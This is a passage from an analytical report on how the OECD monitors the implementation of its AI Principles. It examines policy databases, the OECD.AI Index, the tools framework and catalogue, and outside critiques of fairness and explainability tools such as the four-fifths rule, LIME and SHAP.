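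In 2021, Galindo-Romero and colleagues wrote that monitoring and evaluation "can be expected to expand" as strategies matured. Three years later, the OECD described such mechanisms as "still rare" and predicted their expansion in almost the same words. It also found that initiatives to monitor AI's effects on the labour market, or to help workers through the change, "appear limited to date", which was close to the 2021 finding. Repeating the reviews was useful here because it revealed a lack of progress that a single review could not have shown.

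The questionnaire is the nearest the OECD has come to asking governments what the Principles did for them. Most of those that answered reported benefits, such as guidance for new policies and a shared basis for international work. Others had difficulties, mainly in turning the values-based principles into practical measures, because the principles are so general. Some governments lacked technical knowledge or money. Governments asked the OECD for detailed guidance, technical standards, training and help with drafting policies, and some wanted better monitoring of the Principles. Several said that the Principles could not deal with the risks of AI without regulation.

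The list of difficulties is believable, particularly as governments had little reason to invent them, but the questionnaire cannot show how common they were. The report mostly refers to "some" or "several" adherents. Its chart of AI's opportunities draws on 17 respondents and its chart of risks on only seven, yet the text accompanying the risks chart describes the views of "most Adherents", of which there were 46.

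### Newer counts and a new index

In July 2025 the OECD replaced the database with the Policy Navigator, which has better filters and shows when each entry was last updated. According to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (Choi and Aranda, 2025), it contained over 1,300 initiatives. In March 2025 the old database's page, *National AI policies & strategies*, still gave the figure as over 1,000.

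| Date | Initiatives | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | over 600 | over 60 countries |
| August 2022 | 814 | 61 countries and the EU |
| January 2024 | 1,020 | 70 jurisdictions |
| March 2025 | over 1,000 | 69 countries and territories, and the EU |
| July 2025 | over 1,300 | over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations |

The jump in 2025 came with the change of system and is probably weak evidence of what governments did in those four months. The newer total includes international organisations. By 2026 *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* also had entries for local measures, such as an ordinance on responsible AI in the Argentine municipality of Escobar. The rise from 600 to 1,300 since 2021 therefore partly reflects how the OECD collects its data, and does not show that AI policy has doubled.

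The OECD has since tried to measure implementation more systematically. In February 2026 it published the OECD.AI Index, which combines 28 indicators into scores for the five recommendations to governments. OECD (2026), the technical paper, presents the index as a way to assess how countries implement the Recommendation. It describes the methods used to fill in missing values, put the indicators on a common scale and weight them. The index is a clear advance on counting database entries, and it responds to the call for comparable metrics in Recommendation 2.5.

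The *OECD.AI Index* page makes more cautious claims. It says that the index is neither a country ranking nor "an absolute measure of implementation", and that users should be careful with changes from year to year because the indicators may change. *AI Index* describes an earlier plan to use all ten Principles as the framework, but the published version leaves out the values-based principles, which governments found hardest to put into practice. The index also covers only OECD members, all of which have signed up to the Principles, so it provides no comparison with countries that have not.

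In June 2026 the OECD released an AI Policy Toolkit, which helps officials choose where to act and search for examples from other countries. Like the index, it doesn't rank governments. The launch post, *The OECD AI Policy Toolkit*, argues that finding "concrete, comparable examples" is usually harder for a government than agreeing on principles. Its author expects that within a year there will be concrete cases of the Toolkit moving a country "from principle to practice". A documented case of that kind would be stronger evidence than any number of new database entries, if it also recorded what the government had planned to do before using the Toolkit.

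## How does the tools framework work, and does it separate good tools from bad?

The tools framework is a standard form for describing instruments such as bias tests, guidelines and courses. It helps people find and compare tools, but it does not separate good tools from bad. The OECD's tools report states that the framework does not assess "the quality or completeness" of a tool. The online catalogue that the OECD later built on the framework has the same limit.

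### The survey and the three types of tool

In June 2020 the working group on trustworthy AI surveyed what organisations were doing to make AI systems trustworthy. It received 75 submissions, 51% from the private sector and 7% from the public sector. The initiatives had to be in use or in the process of being put into use, and respondents had to know them well.

An initiative could count towards several Principles. Transparency and explainability was the most common, at 61% of submissions, followed by human-centred values and fairness (60%), accountability (43%), robustness, security and safety (40%), and inclusive growth (29%). These shares describe the organisations that answered, which were not a random sample.

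Each expert in the group then received six to eight randomly chosen submissions, none from their own organisation. The experts carried out 254 reviews, about 3.4 per submission. They ranked the initiatives by relevance to the Principles and noted common strengths and weaknesses. This was the closest the project came to judging quality, but the tools report contains no verdicts on individual entries.

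The paper reports a recurring complaint that the submissions were too different to compare. Some were toolkits that anyone could use to check a system for bias. Others described a single use of AI, such as preventing fraud, and a few just drew attention to a report. The group therefore divided them into tools, use cases and other documents, and built its framework around the tools. This was sensible, because a good fraud detection system doesn't help a hospital make its own AI trustworthy.

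The framework has three types of tool:

- Technical tools deal with the AI system itself. IBM's AI Fairness 360 offers about 70 metrics for finding bias and 10 algorithms for reducing it. Google's Model Card Toolkit helps developers document what a model is for, how they trained it and where its limits lie.
- Procedural tools guide the way an organisation works. Denmark's Algorithm Test asks companies six questions on bias and six on transparency, then recommends improvements. The UK Information Commissioner's Office has guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect.
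- Educational tools teach people about AI or its risks. Denmark's Data Ethical Dilemma Game takes small businesses through common ethical dilemmas. Finland's *Elements of AI* course also belongs to this type.

The boundaries between the types of tools are loose. The framework lists Negotia, a Norwegian system for governing AI at work, as both a procedural and an educational tool. It classes Microsoft's Datasheets for Datasets, which documents training data, as procedural, but classes a Google toolkit that documents models in much the same way as technical. Someone who searched for documentation tools under only one of these two types would miss one of them.

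### Seven dimensions and a worked example

The framework describes every tool under seven headings, or "dimensions". The LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT), one of the OECD's examples, shows what they cover.

LinkedIn released its Fairness Toolkit (LiFT) in August 2020 after using it internally for a year, according to Tech Brew's *LinkedIn Open Sources Algorithmic Auditing Toolkit* (2020). Its entry in the OECD's catalogue, *The LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT)*, describes it as a library for Scala, a programming language, and Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. Developers can use it to look for bias in training data and to check whether a model performs worse for some groups than others, according to VentureBeat's *LinkedIn open sources toolkit to measure AI model fairness*. The working group's chairs write in the OECD's *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?*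 that several projects had used it.

In the table, "inferred" marks entries that follow from the toolkit's purpose or maker and do not come from a published OECD description.

| Dimension | Main fields | LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Name, link, summary | Software that measures fairness by many definitions |
| Origin | Organisation, stakeholder group, country, date | LinkedIn; private sector; United States (inferred); August 2020 |
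| Categorisation | Type of approach, type of tool | Technical; software toolkit |
| Scope | Technology platform, policy area, geographical reach, target users, people affected, stages of the AI lifecycle | Runs on Spark; employment (inferred); international; data scientists and developers (inferred); job seekers (inferred); data processing, model building and verification (inferred) |
| Alignment with international principles | Relevance to each OECD Principle and to the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI | Fairness is the main objective; high relevance to Principle 1.2 (inferred) |
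| Potential for adoption | Maturity, updates, licence, resources needed, staff involved | Used in several projects; open source; medium or high need for expertise and data; low or medium cost; IT staff (inferred) |
| Implementation incentives | Expected benefits, enforcement mechanisms | At least two benefits, probably including better results (inferred); no enforcement mechanism |

A recruitment company could learn from this that the toolkit is free, needs skilled staff, and deals with bias rather than security. But the company would not learn which of the many definitions of fairness suits its own case, or whether LinkedIn's recommendations became any fairer. The phrase "used in several projects" is evidence that people adopted the toolkit, but not that it worked.

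Even comparisons between tools are less reliable than the framework's format suggests. Representatives of the organisations that made the seven sample tools also classified them, and a footnote calls the ratings of the resources needed "subjective assessments", so different makers may rate the same level of expertise as "medium" or "high". Makers also have an interest in saying that their tools need few resources, are widely useful and are relevant to many Principles. The benefits listed are also the ones the makers expected, most often a lower risk that the AI system fails.

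Some entries also go out of date. Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source software, recorded in about 2024 that LiFT's code had last changed in May 2023. The framework has a field for how a tool is kept up to date, but the field is only useful if someone checks the answer.

### From the planned database to the catalogue

The tools report describes a planned public database, open to submissions, where organisations would enter their own tools and OECD staff would vet the information for "accuracy and neutrality". Regular reviews would remove any tool that had gone two years without a response or an update. This would clear out abandoned entries, but the maker of a useless tool could keep it listed by answering the OECD's messages.

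The report also proposed a more promising step for a later stage, which was to collect case studies. These would record what happened when an organisation used a tool, including the actual costs and benefits, the tool's strengths and weaknesses, and any risks. With enough case studies, users could have started to tell which tools worked and for whom.

The database became the OECD.AI Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) counted 938 tools there on 17 July 2025. Of these, 24 were trust or quality marks, which certify that an AI system or organisation meets certain criteria.

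The rules for adding tools are now broader than the 2021 plan. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, people can submit tools made by others as well as their own. The OECD also automatically collects popular software from GitHub, a site where developers share code. It measures popularity by "stars" and "forks", roughly bookmarks and copies, and takes the top 10% for each Principle, though another passage on the same page gives the figure as 1%. ChatGPT then fills in fields such as the relevant Principle and the target users, before a further review. Popularity is reasonable evidence that developers find software usable, but they may still be using it for the wrong job.

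The OECD is unclear about how much it checks the tools in its catalogue. The catalogue's rules say that staff vet submissions for "accuracy and objectivity", and the form for new entries, *Submit a tool to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics*, also says that submissions will be vetted. Yet a disclaimer says the tools are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD". The most likely explanation is that staff check a tool's description but not the tool itself. Readers could easily miss this distinction, and companies have a reason to blur it. Holistic AI, which sells software and audits for AI governance, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products and introduced the list with "The approved tools include".

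The catalogue is also less selective than the survey was, in that it includes entries that are hardly tools for trustworthy AI. In June 2026 the OECD added FlowMS, a system that uses AI to detect unusual water use in Amazon's buildings. In 2020 the working group would probably have called it a use case and left it out.

Users can now submit their experiences with tools, as envisaged in the 2021 report, but some of the OECD's entries had none, including those for a fairness checklist and a report on tools for auditing AI in recruitment. The recruitment report found such auditing tools "often inadequate" for ensuring compliance with British equality law. So the catalogue contains some evidence about quality, but readers have to happen upon it.

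### What seven companies reported

Business at OECD, which represents companies at the organisation, engaged two researchers from the business school INSEAD to study how some of its members put the Principles into practice. One of them, Theodoros Evgeniou, also belonged to the OECD working group. For *Implementing the OECD AI Principles*, Evgeniou and Boza (2022) interviewed Amazon Web Services, AXA, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NEC and PwC. Each company presented a tool or practice and explained how it worked, who used it and what had been difficult.

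The interviews revealed practical limits that would probably not be recorded in the framework's fields. AXA's Fairness Compass is a decision tree that helps a team choose a definition of fairness. It worked only for classification, such as accepting or rejecting a claim, and not for predicting a quantity such as a price. Meta's "Why Am I Seeing This" explains to Facebook users why a post or an advertisement appears. Meta had expected to use the same method for every version, but ended up developing a different one for each. It also found that a long, exact list of the signals behind a recommendation did not help ordinary users understand it.

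Evgeniou and Boza conclude that no single method suits every system, and that real change comes when companies give staff full-time responsibility for AI governance. The advice is plausible, but it relies on companies' accounts of their own tools, with no comparison of results before and after adopting them. Business at OECD also used the study to ask regulators to allow different approaches, which its members presumably wanted already. The project is more useful as a guide to introducing a tool than as a test of whether tools work.

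### The World Privacy Forum's criticism

The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, examined whether the methods inside these tools are sound. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) surveyed more than 30 AI governance tools and related items, mostly from governments and international organisations, and studied in detail the 18 that fully met their definition of a governance tool. They also interviewed experts and read research from 2017 to 2023 on ways of measuring fairness and explaining AI decisions.

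They picked three contested methods from that research and looked for them in the 18 tools. Seven of the tools (38.9%) mentioned, recommended or used at least one.

One method is the four-fifths rule, which US authorities use as a first check on hiring. It divides each group's hiring rate by the rate for the most successful group, and a ratio below 80% suggests discrimination. If an employer hires 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the ratio is 67% and the employer fails the check. Under the US guidelines, however, smaller differences can also be discriminatory, and larger ones sometimes are not. Some software turns the 80% threshold into an automatic test and applies it outside hiring and outside the United States, where it may have no legal meaning.

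The other two, LIME and SHAP, explain an AI system's output. LIME makes many small changes to one input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features according to how much each adds, on average, when combined with the others. Both typically explain a single decision. Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, reports from the study that they can mislead people who use them to explain a whole complex model. Kaye and Dixon also cite an early adversarial test in which both methods failed to work as intended.

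The OECD's catalogue, which had opened earlier that year, was one of the seven tools. Kaye and Dixon list 15 entries in it that involve the contested methods, although they give the number as "at least 12" in their summary. Two of the 15, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's InterpretML, had already appeared as examples in the 2021 tools report.

In an interview for Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, Kaye said that 38% of the tools (seven of 18) "included faulty AI fixes". That is too strong, because a tool counted if it merely mentioned one of the three methods the study examined. The US Government Accountability Office's framework counts because it gives AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance. A document from Singapore's Monetary Authority counts even though a related paper warns that explanation techniques "may themselves introduce bias". The objection to AI Fairness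 360 concerns only one algorithm in a large toolkit, and Kaye and Dixon themselves note that researchers disagree about how well these methods work. The study is also too small to establish what share of governance tools are bad.

Its criticism of the framework is more convincing. A method that is sound in one setting can be wrong in another, but the 2021 form has no field for where a tool should not be used. Kaye and Dixon proposed a revised version with fields for the intended context, evidence of validity and reliability, user reviews, and conflicts of interest. Both belonged to the OECD's expert network, and Dixon had helped create the catalogue.

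Karine Perset, who co-wrote the policies report, told Andrews that the OECD agreed with the concerns but could not vet every tool and did not endorse any. It was working on a way for people to report problems. Nobody could test hundreds of tools in every setting where someone might use them, but the OECD could have put a warning on the 15 entries without testing anything, since Kaye and Dixon had already named them.

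The catalogue has since added technical standards from the AI Standards Hub, as Khullar announced in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*. The fairness checklist's entry has a "Modify this tool" link, which might be a way to submit corrections. But in July 2026 the catalogue's description of its rules mentioned no way to report a faulty tool and no test of quality.

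### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Papademas and colleagues found that transparency was the most common objective across the whole catalogue, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability, and educational tools were the rarest type. The trust marks mostly covered testing and monitoring finished systems, with much less on design and data collection, where problems such as biased data often begin.

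These gaps are worth knowing about, but the study used the OECD's labels without checking them, and ChatGPT had assigned some of those labels. The shortage of explainability tools may partly result from labelling, since the OECD's Principle 1.3 combines explainability with transparency. The number of tools is also a poor guide to whether more are needed, because one good security toolkit could be more useful than fifty mediocre ones.

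The best evidence on whether makers test their tools comes from outside the catalogue. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with 1,313 papers and selected 226 tools that gave concrete guidance. Only 36.3% came with any sign that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective, and even a hypothetical case study counted as a check. The share shown to help in real use is therefore at most 36.3%, and probably much lower.

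The figure may not hold for the OECD's catalogue, which includes commercial products and government guidelines that a search of research papers would miss. But users can't check this with the 2021 framework, because it has no field for test results. Its "maturity" field runs from "project stage" to "implemented in multiple projects", so a tool that passed a careful trial can look the same as one that nobody has tested.
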